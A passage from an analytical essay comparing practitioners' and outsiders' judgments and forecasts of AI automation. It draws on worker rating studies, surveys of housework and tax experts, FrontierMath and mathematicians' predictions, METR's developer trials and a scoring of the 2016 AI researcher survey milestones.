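If professional opinion is the standard, the crowd workers' verdict of parity was roughly two to five years early. Microsoft announced parity for Chinese to English in 2018. Professionals still preferred the human versions in 2020, but by 2023 they ranked the human translation 12th of 16. That human translation had errors in 87% of its passages, so a better translator might have kept the lead for longer. An error of a few years is serious for a translator deciding whether to retrain, but it is much smaller than the twenty-year difference that wording made to the surgeon forecasts. The arrival date of the 2016 survey's translation milestone also depends on who judges the translations, which affects how to score the forecasts.

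### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

Practitioners have also judged AI's work in many jobs besides translation. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, with 60,845 ratings of AI answers to 6,648 work tasks.

The team started from the task descriptions in O\*NET, the American database that Frey and Osborne had used. GPT-4 selected the tasks for which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, which removed purely physical work. GPT-5 then turned each description into a concrete assignment. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked whether the assignment was realistic and typical, and could reject it if not. Each worker then rated answers from five AI models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025.

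Answers were scored from 1 to 9 on how a hypothetical manager would see them. A 7 meant the answer was good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than that. Of the answers, 60% scored at least 7, about half scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These averages include old and small models. For the leading models, the success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

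Success varied by field, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. So did the effect of task length. The last column below gives the approximate change in the success rate when a task takes ten times as long, calculated from the study's estimates:

| Field | Usable unedited | Average task length (hours) | Effect of tenfold length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | No clear effect |
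| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 | −8 points |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 | −7 points |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 | No clear effect |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 | −9 points |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | No clear effect |

The table's ratings cover only tasks with a substantial written part, which may take up an hour of a mechanic's week but most of a lawyer's day. An outsider could easily misread the table as showing that machines are closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers.

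People who know AI often use the length of a task to predict what AI will be able to do next. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has found that success on software and research tasks drops steeply as tasks get longer. With METR's slope, as Mertens and colleagues report it, a 60% success rate falls to about 34% when tasks become ten times longer. With the average slope in the workers' ratings, it falls only to about 53%. A researcher who generalised from software would therefore expect long tasks to protect other occupations far more than the workers' ratings suggest, and would predict automation too late, whereas the critics say that outsiders predict it too early.

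Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope depends on how many steps rely on earlier ones. One early mistake may make a long program fail, whereas the sections of a long report may not depend on each other. That could explain the differences between fields, but some of those differences may be noise. The study has only 600 ratings for legal work, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. It has over 5,000 for healthcare practitioners, so the near absence of an effect there is more convincing. The type of field also cannot fully explain the contrast with METR, because even for computing tasks the slope in the workers' ratings is much flatter than METR's.

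### Biases in workers' own ratings

Part of the contrast may come from the raters. A test can show that a program fails, but a worker reading a plausible report may not notice that a figure in it is wrong. If readers miss more mistakes in complicated work, long tasks will look easier for AI than they are. Popov's linguists found many errors that quicker annotators had missed, so an experienced worker who reads fast may also rate the work too highly.

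The study did not tell workers that the answers came from AI, which should limit both hostility to a competitor and enthusiasm for a new tool, though some must have guessed. The team excluded people who failed more than one of four attention checks, gave nearly identical ratings throughout or rushed through the pages. In all, it threw out and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected. This makes the remaining ratings more trustworthy, but it also shows that many paid raters do not read carefully.

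The workers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the team could confirm work histories only for some of them. Those people's ratings did not differ meaningfully from the rest. Six months in a job is enough to learn its routines but perhaps not its rare disasters, which a surgeon with twenty years' experience would take into account. The order of the answers also had some effect. Early in the study, everyone saw the models in a fixed order, and the apparent effect of task length was about 50% larger than after the team began to shuffle them.

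Ratings also varied with the rater. Older workers gave higher ratings, even after the team controlled for education, income and some other differences. The effect is small, about 4 percentage points in the success rate for a 30-year difference in age, and it may partly reflect the kinds of tasks that older people chose to rate. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* says that human judges of translation differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency, among other things, and there is no reason to expect paralegals or nurses to be more uniform.

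Workers may also hold people and machines to different standards. In the OECD's follow-up study, some experts said they expected more of a human than of a machine when a task involved dealing with people. A worker who does not know that a machine wrote an answer cannot lower the standard for it, and so may rate it more harshly than a customer would rate a product sold as AI.

These ratings differ from real work most in the assignments themselves. Each was about 150 words long and contained all the information needed to complete it, and the models' answers could not exceed 700 words. In an office, much of the work is finding that information, by asking a client the right question or remembering how a similar case went wrong. The workers could reject an unrealistic assignment, but they could not rate how well a model would have done without a written assignment. The 60% is therefore evidence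 about the written part of a task after someone has worked out what the task is.

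## Whether people who do the work forecast better

Practitioners might judge AI's present work better than outsiders do and still make worse forecasts. For example, a translator who can find a machine's mistakes today may misjudge how many will remain in five years.

A direct test would be to ask practitioners and outsiders to forecast the same thing and then wait for the outcome. Few researchers have managed both. Forecasts about automating housework are a partial substitute, because every AI expert knows something about housework and some know far more than others.

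### Housework in Britain and Japan

For *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan about 17 household tasks between September 2020 and June 2021. The experts worked in academia, corporate laboratories, start-ups and business roles such as venture capital. The team deliberately recruited women, who are scarce in the field. For each task, the experts saw a short description and the time that women and men currently spend on it. They then estimated what percentage of that time AI could take over within five and within ten years.

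The team used the Delphi method. After the first estimates, it asked the people with the highest and lowest figures for each task to explain their estimates in writing. Everyone then saw the group's results and the anonymous explanations, and 57 of the 65 changed at least some of their answers. But the average standard deviation of the ten-year estimates fell only from 28 to 24 percentage points.

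On average, the experts thought AI could take over 27% of the time spent on a task within five years and 39% within ten. The ten-year estimates ranged from 21% for physical childcare to 59% for grocery shopping, with averages of 44% for housework and 28% for care work. Estimates varied more between experts than between tasks. The most pessimistic expert averaged 9% across all 17 tasks and the most optimistic 72%.

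The averages also varied with the experts' country and sex:

| Ten-year estimate | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 46% | 35% |
| Women | 38% | 38% |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on who does the chores. Working-age men in Japan spend 18% as much time on domestic work as women do, compared with 56% in the UK. In a 2016 survey, only about half of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any. A male expert in Japan may therefore have little idea how much people would pay to avoid it. Several of the Japanese men justified their low estimates by saying that demand was weak and the machines were expensive. One of the Japanese women replied, in effect, that people already pay high prices for good rice cookers and vacuum cleaners.

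This explanation concerns what households would buy, but the instructions had told the experts to consider only technical feasibility. Many still wrote about privacy, household budgets or whether society would let machines look after children. One expert said they knew the rule but could not follow it, because what companies develop depends on what people are likely to use. Experience of housework may therefore have changed the experts' views of the market more than their views of how hard the work is to automate.

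The results also fit poorly with the critics' claim that work looks easier from outside. If it does, the people who do the fewest chores should give the highest estimates. British men did give higher estimates than British women. But in Japan, where the sexes differ most in how much housework they do, men gave the lowest estimates of any group. Women in the two countries gave almost identical averages (38.0% and 37.5%), so nearly all the difference between the countries came from the men.

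All of this is weak evidence. The 65 people formed four groups, which averaged about 16 members each. The team found them through media reports, speaker lists, its own contacts and referrals, and warns that age differences could explain some of the results. At ten years, the gap between Japanese men and women was only two points, while individual answers typically varied by about 22. The kind of job mattered about as much. Experts in corporate laboratories and start-ups averaged 35%, below academics (40%) and business people (42%), the opposite of what one would expect from Tichy's finding about optimistic specialists.

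The study shows that forecasts vary with the forecaster's background, but it cannot show whose were better. Scoring them would require measuring how much of each chore machines can do, and time-use surveys record only what households do.

### Tax advisers and an institute's figures

Everyone on the housework panel was an AI expert of some kind. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, went to practitioners instead. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they surveyed Germany's registered tax advisers and kept 1,736 responses, mostly from people with small practices. Respondents estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations machines could already do. The researchers compared the answers with figures from the Institute for Employment Research, which belongs to Germany's federal employment agency:

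| Occupation | Institute's figure | Respondents who gave a lower one |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% |

Brüll and colleagues conclude that firms systematically underestimate how automatable the work is. The row for tax clerks is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the benchmark there is 100% and every wrong guess is therefore an underestimate.

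The institute's figures are themselves expert judgments. Specialists decide which of an occupation's core tasks a computer or computer-controlled machine could do without help, using current technology. The institute then calculates the share of core tasks that machines could do, counting every task equally, however long it takes. Suppose machines can do four of an adviser's five core tasks, but the fifth, talking clients through difficult decisions, fills 60% of the week. The institute's method gives 80%, the correct share of tasks, while an adviser thinking of hours would say 40%, the correct share of time.

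Errors by either group could therefore explain the gap. Many advisers may not know what current software can do. In the smallest firms, with up to three employees, more than two-thirds of respondents said they never used generative AI. But the institute's specialists may also have missed what makes a routine-looking task difficult, as some of the OECD's computer scientists suspected they themselves were doing with metalwork. An earlier experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues, cited by Brüll and colleagues, found that workers underestimate the automatability of their own occupations, but it has the same weakness because it relied on the same institute's figures.

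The advisers ranked the four occupations in much the same order as the institute, with clerks the most automatable, then assistants, then the two senior professions.

The researchers then showed a random three-quarters of the respondents some or all of the institute's figures next to their own, and let everyone answer again. Those who saw all four figures raised their estimates by an average of 13 percentage points for clerks and 12 for assistants, but only about 9 for advisers and auditors. Nearly all the respondents were tax advisers, so the jobs for which they raised their estimates least were the most senior ones, including their own. Pride would explain this pattern, but so would the fact that people who know a job well have less reason to defer to an outside estimate.

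### How much human help a task needs

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 52 AI experts and 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. The survey ran from January to May 2025, and workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. Both groups used a five-level scale of human involvement. At level 1, AI handles the task alone; at level 3, a person and an AI work as equal partners; and at level 5, the AI cannot function without a person's continuous involvement.

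The workers and the experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of the tasks. If both groups had picked among the five levels at random, with equal chances for each, they would have matched on about 20%. The workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5% of the tasks, and less for about a quarter.

The two groups answered slightly different questions, so this result does not necessarily show that workers underestimate AI. The experts judged what was feasible with existing systems. The workers said how much they would need to collaborate with an AI to do the task effectively, and Shao and colleagues treat those answers as the level of collaboration that workers want. Workers who would like to keep a task also have a motive to report that it needs a person. When a companion question asked how far they would like AI to take a task over,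 support for automation tended to be lower for tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and where they worried about losing their jobs (−0.22).

The experts' ratings are not a firm standard either. Shao and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with one another using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the experts agreed no more than if their ratings had been shuffled among the tasks. The experts scored 0.539 when they rated AI's capability and 0.511 when they rated the human involvement needed. On the second question, they disagreed about half as much as chance would produce. The experts partly agreed, but a worker who disagreed with one of them about a task would often have found another expert who disagreed with that expert too.

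Some of the experts' ratings of whole occupations could soon be compared with stronger evidence. The experts rated 16 of the 104 occupations as mostly level 1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. They rated only two, aerospace engineers and mathematicians, as mostly level 5, where human involvement is essential.

### Mathematicians and FrontierMath

The experts rated the AI systems of early 2025, and their rating for mathematics was out of date within about a year. Mathematicians themselves had made the same mistake in a forecast.

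FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematical problems run by Epoch AI. Each answer is a single exact number, usually a very long one, so nobody has to check a proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by one of the researchers who wrote problems for it, recounts its history. When it launched in December 2024, the best AI score was 2%, and the feeling was that the first three tiers would be safe from AI for years and that it would not get beyond 5%. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, predicted that the third tier would "resist AIs for several years" (Wolf, 2025). Within months, models were solving between 10% and 25% of the problems.

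Epoch AI responded in May 2025 by flying thirty mathematicians and physicists to Berkeley to write a fourth tier of problems that might occupy a professional. The best models had scored close to zero on this tier that April. They reached about 10% in October and 90% by the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% in September.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the fourth tier, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a reason to doubt that OpenAI's models scored well because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.4, an earlier model, solved 55% of the fourth-tier problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, but only 25% of those OpenAI could access.

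Mathematicians also made forecasts about research, which involves more than solving set problems. Around the time of the launch, Epoch AI interviewed Tao and three others. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years, because people would first need long experience of working with it. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in "about ten years or so". He was sure it would take more than one year and almost sure it would take less than a hundred.

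Less than two years later, AI was solving open problems on its own. In 2026 Epoch AI added 49 unsolved problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that by the autumn, AI alone had solved five of them and people working with AI had solved another five. A public model, Claude Fable, had also found a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

One could still defend Tao's forecast by arguing that research includes finding good questions. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes a "Birch Test", named after the mathematician Bryan Birch. To pass it, an AI must come up with a conjecture without human steering that is clear enough to state and hard enough for mathematicians to want to work on it. No major conjecture had passed by autumn 2026. Judging whether machines can "do research" therefore takes some knowledge of what researchers do, even when nobody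 disputes the machines' proofs.

The mathematicians described the obstacles facing AI systems sensibly but lacked a good estimate of how long those obstacles would last. Tao said that AI systems were bad at learning from a failed attempt, and that a specialised area might offer only a dozen relevant papers to learn from. Developers got round these obstacles, partly by training models on problems whose answers software can check, and partly by letting them compute for longer on each question. Knowing more mathematics would not have given the mathematicians a good estimate of how long this would take.

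Knowing both the work and AI does not guarantee a good forecast. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has tested AI models for years. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he bet in March 2025 that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. By February 2026, with four years of the bet remaining, he expected to lose. He had badly misjudged the pace of progress, but he revised his forecast within a year.

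Borcherds had seen this kind of mistake in chess. Strong players told him 20 or 30 years ago that computers would soon hit a wall because there were things about chess they would never understand. But in 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy used chess to predict further progress. Machines had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so he predicted that theorem proving would follow in 2030. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, and the forecast now looks too cautious. One good guess is little evidence of forecasting skill, though. The dates AI researchers have given in surveys for mathematical milestones are a fairer test of what outsiders know.

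### Programmers against the clock

Programmers overestimated AI, whereas mathematicians had expected too little of it. METR tested programmers' expectations in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial ran from February to June 2025, overlapping with the Stanford survey in which AI experts rated programming as work that AI could mostly do alone.

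Sixteen developers took part. They had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and these were demanding projects that averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. The developers finished 246 jobs, which took about two hours each.

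METR also described the trial in detail to 54 machine learning experts and 34 economists, and offered them money for accurate predictions. Negative figures in the table mean that AI saves time:

| | Change in time with AI | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, beforehand | −24% | 43 |
| Developers, looking back | −20% | 39 |
| Machine learning experts | −38% | 57 |
| Economists | −39% | 58 |
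| **Measured result** | **+19%** | |

AI tools made the developers slower, although the developers, economists and machine learning experts had all predicted a speedup. The developers, who did the work, made the least inaccurate forecasts. The machine learning experts did no better than the economists, despite their knowledge of AI. Those two groups' forecasts were within one percentage point of each other, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

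Becker and colleagues think the slowdown came partly from the AI lacking knowledge that the developers had. The projects had high standards and many unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the tools slowed them down most on the kinds of task they knew best. The developers therefore had the relevant task knowledge but did not fully use it in their forecasts.

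After months of work with the tools, the developers still wrongly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. No developer did the same job both with and without AI, so none could see the difference directly. They practised every day, but without the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein's second condition for reliable intuition requires.

The developers were much better at comparing jobs. Their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it, which mainly shows they could tell a long job from a short one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analysed a second METR trial and found that developers had some idea of where AI would help. On jobs they expected AI to shorten substantially, AI saved an estimated 12% of the time, compared with 6% across all jobs.

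METR began that second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI now reduced the returning developers' task time by 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

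These later results make the original forecast look less bad. The developers' prediction of a 24% saving was off by 43 percentage points in the spring of 2025, but it falls within the range for the returning developers some months later. As a forecast of when AI would save them a quarter of their time, it may have been less than a year too early. When a technology is improving quickly, a large error about the size of an effect can amount to a small error about its timing.

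The trial had 16 developers working on projects they knew very well, so it provides little evidence about programmers starting on unfamiliar code. It also measured how much AI helps a person, not when AI could replace one. But it is one of the few studies with forecasts of the same quantity from both practitioners and outsiders, and a measurement to compare them with.

### AI researchers and their own job

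AI researchers are practitioners when they forecast the automation of their own job. In 2016 they expected it to be automated last of the survey's four jobs, and their median estimate was a 1% chance within 20 years, half of which have now passed.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked in several ways how much more valuable their work was because of AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If AI multiplies the value of someone's work by m, the share that would vanish without it is

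1 − 1/m

which gives 29% for a multiplier of 1.4 and 50% for a multiplier of 2. On one version of the question, respondents put the multiplier at 1.3 a year earlier and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027, when AI would account for 60% of the value by the same arithmetic.

These people were estimating something that programmers had estimated badly in METR's own trial. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR examined the seven respondents who had claimed the most, each with at least two answers of ten times or more. It could inspect published work for two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

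METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that they adjusted their answers because they knew about the earlier trial, though it acknowledges that they may have overcorrected or may do different work. If this explanation is right, learning about someone else's measured mistake can help people correct their own estimates when daily practice has not.

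Time savings can look far larger than gains in value. In an analysis of records from coding agents, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff completed the tasks they gave to the agent 1.5 to 13 times as fast in January 2026. It treats those figures as a soft upper bound, because doing some tasks ten times as fast does not make a person ten times as productive overall.

The 2016 forecast of a 1% chance that AI researchers' work would be automated by 2036 now looks very low, because machines already account for a substantial part of the value of research work, even after allowing generously for exaggeration. The forecast has not failed yet, since a researcher who produces twice as much with AI still has a job. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved the date for the automation of their own job about 22 years closer.

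Why did they put it so late to begin with? Peter Bloem's defence was that AI research is logically the last job, or tied for last, because machines that could do it would quickly automate everything else. Let A be the year when machines can do AI research, S the year when they can do surgery, and g the number of years that machine researchers would need to crack surgery. Bloem's argument then amounts to

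S ≤ A + g

If machines can do AI research in 2040 and need five more years for surgery, they must be able to do surgery by 2045. But the rule doesn't limit how long after surgery AI research can be automated.

In 2016 the researchers predicted that surgery would be automated in about 2053 and their own job after 2100, more than 85 years away. Bloem's rule allows that gap of about fifty years but doesn't explain it, because the rule also allows both to be automated in the same year. To put AI research so much later, the researchers must also have thought that their work was exceptionally hard to automate.

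The rule is also looser than it seems, because g may not be small. Even brilliant machine researchers would have to build surgical robots, test them on patients and make them cheaper than surgeons. If all that took 15 years, AI research could be automated up to 15 years before surgery. Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox implies the same order.

That leaves the belief that AI research is exceptionally hard, which could come from pride, self-interest or knowledge of the difficulties. The large revision between 2022 and 2023 counts somewhat against pride. People protecting their status should be slow to accept that a machine could replace them, and the tax advisers did revise their estimates for their own job less than those for their clerks' jobs. The AI researchers, however, revised their estimates for their own job much more than those for surgery or shop work. The Stanford experts also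 rated programming, a large part of many AI researchers' work, as something AI could mostly do alone.

The AI researchers' original forecast looks more like the mathematicians' error. In 2016 they could list, from daily experience, what machines could not do in their field, and they expected those obstacles to last. Self-interest may still have influenced the forecast, but it does not necessarily lead to later dates. A researcher whose employer sells AI has a reason to say that machines will soon do everything, including research.

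To separate pride from knowledge, a survey would have to ask both surgeons and AI researchers when each of the two jobs will be automated. If surgeons also expected AI research to be automated last, pride would be a less likely explanation for the researchers' ranking. If each group expected its own job to be automated fifty years after the other's, at least one group would be wrong about the order.

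## How past forecasts turned out

The 32 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey ranged from winning at Angry Birds to writing a best-selling novel. Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent thought 28 of them more likely than not within ten years in one wording of the question, and 16 in the other. (The published count of 20 combines the two.)

### Scoring the 32 milestones

Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked the list in February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could manage it within a year, so he allowed a year's delay and compared what labs had publicly achieved with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

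The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Levermore also calculated that they would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to happen 1.5 times as fast. So they had the overall pace about right up to early 2023.

The researchers could have been right about the pace of progress without knowing which tasks AI would manage first. To test this, Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones, and the score worsened to 0.31. Shuffling keeps the overall level of optimism the same and removes only the link between each forecast and its task. For example, if researchers give AI a 90% chance of winning at poker and a 10% chance of winning a mathematics contest, and only the poker win happens, their score is 0.01. With the two forecasts swapped, it is 0.81. If the strong version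 of the critics' claim were true, swapping forecasts would improve the score as often as it worsened it.

Levermore ran only one shuffle, though, and his table makes it possible to work out the average of all of them. He rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, which left 24 at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. Ten of the 32 milestones happened, or 31%. A 10% forecast attached to a random milestone therefore has an expected score of

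0.31 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.69 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.26

The same calculation gives 0.25 for a 50% forecast and 0.56 for the 90% one. Averaged over the whole list, a shuffle should score about 0.27. Levermore's shuffle was unlucky, and about one in six scores as badly. About one in nine scores at least as well as the researchers did, so this test alone is not strong evidence that their forecasts contained information about the order of the tasks, though they probably contained some.

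Someone who knew only that 31% of the tasks would happen could have given each one a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. Nobody knew that figure in 2016, so the researchers deserve credit for judging the pace of AI well enough to come close to it. But their score doesn't show that they could tell which tasks were more likely to happen.

Levermore's rounding probably understates how much the researchers knew. For writing Python code, their median answers were a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. A straight line between those points gives about 24% at 5.5 years, but Levermore counted the forecast as 10%, so the researchers scored worse than they should have when models learned to write Python.

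Levermore also warns that his verdicts are somewhat subjective, and gives a range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones reached. One of the closest calls was whether AI could write a high school history essay that would get high marks. Levermore decided that it could not yet, while Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, decided that ChatGPT could. Changing that one verdict would worsen the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.24.

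### The record to December 2026

The table lists the milestones that were reached early or whose forecast date has passed, grouped by kind of work. The forecasts are medians from the version of the survey that asked for dates.

| | Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Write simple Python programs | 10 years (2026) | Done in 2021 |
| | Sort lists far longer than any in training | 5 years (2021) | Done in 2022 |
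| | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 4 years (2020) | Not done by 2023 |
| Language | Do phone banking as well as a person | 6 years (2022) | Not done by early 2023, unclear since |
| | Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 7 years (2023) | Done at about that time for major languages |
| | Write a good high school history essay | 7 years (2023) | Done in 2023, or slightly later |
| | Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 years (2026) | Unclear |
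| Physical work | Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 5.5 years (2021–22) | Close in 2026, but probably still slower |
| | Beat the best human runners over 5 km | 10 years (2026) | Done in 2026 |
| Mathematics | Match the best in the Putnam competition | 35 years (2051) | Done by 2025 |
| | Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 years (2066) | Proving done in 2026 |

**Computing.** AI learned to program about five years earlier than the researchers forecast, but it was late on games. They gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best Angry Birds players within six years, and it had still not done so when Alexander wrote in 2023. These errors may reflect what labs work on as much as how hard the tasks are. If no lab tries a task, nobody finds out whether it is feasible. Levermore points out that his count of achievements is probably too low for this reason.

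Several language milestones that researchers expected to take ten years, including transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, had been met by 2022. Milestones with earlier forecast dates are harder to score. The result for translation depends largely on who judges it. The milestone requires only the standard of someone fluent but untrained in translation, and by 2023 professional annotators were already ranking some machine translations above human ones. Levermore still marked it as unmet in February 2023.

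The automation of phone banking has run at least a little behind the forecast. A bank can report how many calls its software handles, but that number does not show whether the software handles an unusual request as well as an experienced employee would.

Forecasts for the song milestone depended heavily on how the survey question was worded. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of composing a Top 40 song within ten years when asked for a date, but a 27.5% chance when asked for a probability. The survey therefore gives two different forecasts of whether AI would have composed such a song by now. In November 2025 an AI-generated country song topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, but topping that chart takes far fewer buyers than reaching the Top 40. The milestone requires only a song "good enough" for the Top 40, and a good song by an unknown act can miss the chart for lack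 of promotion.

**Physical work.** The forecast for the 5 km race was almost exactly right. In April 2026 a robot made by the phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, navigating by itself (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). The human record was 57:20. At the robot's average pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, faster than anyone has run it. A year earlier the forecast had looked very unlikely to come true, because the winning robot in 2025 took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds (WSLS, *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing*, 2026).

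The researchers expected laundry folding to be automated more than four years before the race, but it has turned out to be harder. Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that roboticists consider running fast on a known course far easier for a machine than folding clothes. A shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it. According to 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), some robots in August 2026 needed minutes to fold a single garment and could fail on unfamiliar ones. A Japanese company that had earlier unveiled a $16,000 folding machine filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

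Home robots have since done better. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) summarises results that the start-up Sunday published in December 2026 for its robot Memo. Over several weeks in 20 homes it had never seen, Memo did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments, working without remote control 99.8% of the time. *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* (Nikitas, 2026) reports that another robot folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without help, with a success rate of 99.5% by its maker's count. Neither result shows that a robot can fold as fast as a shop employee, which the milestone also requires. The researchers' forecast was therefore at least four years too early.

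**Mathematics.** The researchers' forecast was wrong by decades. They expected AI to take until about 2051 to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90.

The researchers predicted that AI would prove publishable theorems in 2066. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The proofs came forty years earlier than predicted, but the milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems. That part is less settled, since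 no major AI-generated conjecture had passed the Birch Test by the autumn.

Later surveys only partly corrected the mistake. In 2022, respondents moved their forecasts to 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for the theorems. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which Todd cites, the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054, but AI seems to have done so less than two years after the survey.

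These errors came from misjudging which abilities machines would acquire quickly, a question on which AI researchers are supposed to be the experts, rather than from ignorance of the work. Their forecasts for folding laundry were too early, although they fold their own, and their forecasts for mathematics were far too late, although many of them use a good deal of it in their jobs. Moravec's paradox would have suggested later dates for laundry and earlier ones for theorems, and most of them presumably knew of it.

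The errors also affected the order of the tasks. The researchers expected machines to fold laundry 44.5 years before they proved theorems, but machines have already proved the theorems, while shop employees probably still fold laundry faster. A uniform bias would not have changed the order, but the forecasts were too early for physical work and too late for mathematics. This weakens the case for relying on the order of jobs in these surveys while ignoring the dates.

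The four groups don't support many further conclusions. Two of them contain only two milestones each, so a different verdict on laundry or theorems would change the results. The milestones also aren't independent. Large language models account for most of the milestones reached earlier than forecast in programming, language and mathematics, so the researchers may have made one large mistake about that technology rather than a dozen separate ones.

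### Always about five years away

Alexander was at first impressed by the 2016 forecasts. By his count, six milestones came before their median dates and six came after, and only Angry Birds missed its 90% date. He then looked at the 2022 survey, which asked mostly different people the same questions in the same words.

AI had already done some of the tasks on the list when the respondents were surveyed in 2022. An AI beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected that in 2027. Models had been writing simple Python programs and sorting unfamiliar images into groups since 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025.

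Respondents may have reinterpreted the question because they assumed nobody would ask about something that had already happened. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. These were still in the future, so it was not odd to ask when they would happen. The right answer was "almost immediately", but the median answers were between four and ten years. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to become able to do tasks and the order in which it did.

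His explanation is that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for a task of medium difficulty, rather than really forecasting, and would have picked much the same number in any year. Someone using this method could answer "six years" in both 2016 and 2022. For something that happened in 2022, the first answer would be exactly right and the second would be six years too late. If everyone did this, the predicted dates would move six years later between the two surveys. If everyone had a firm date in mind, the dates would not move. The median date moved by three years, halfway between.

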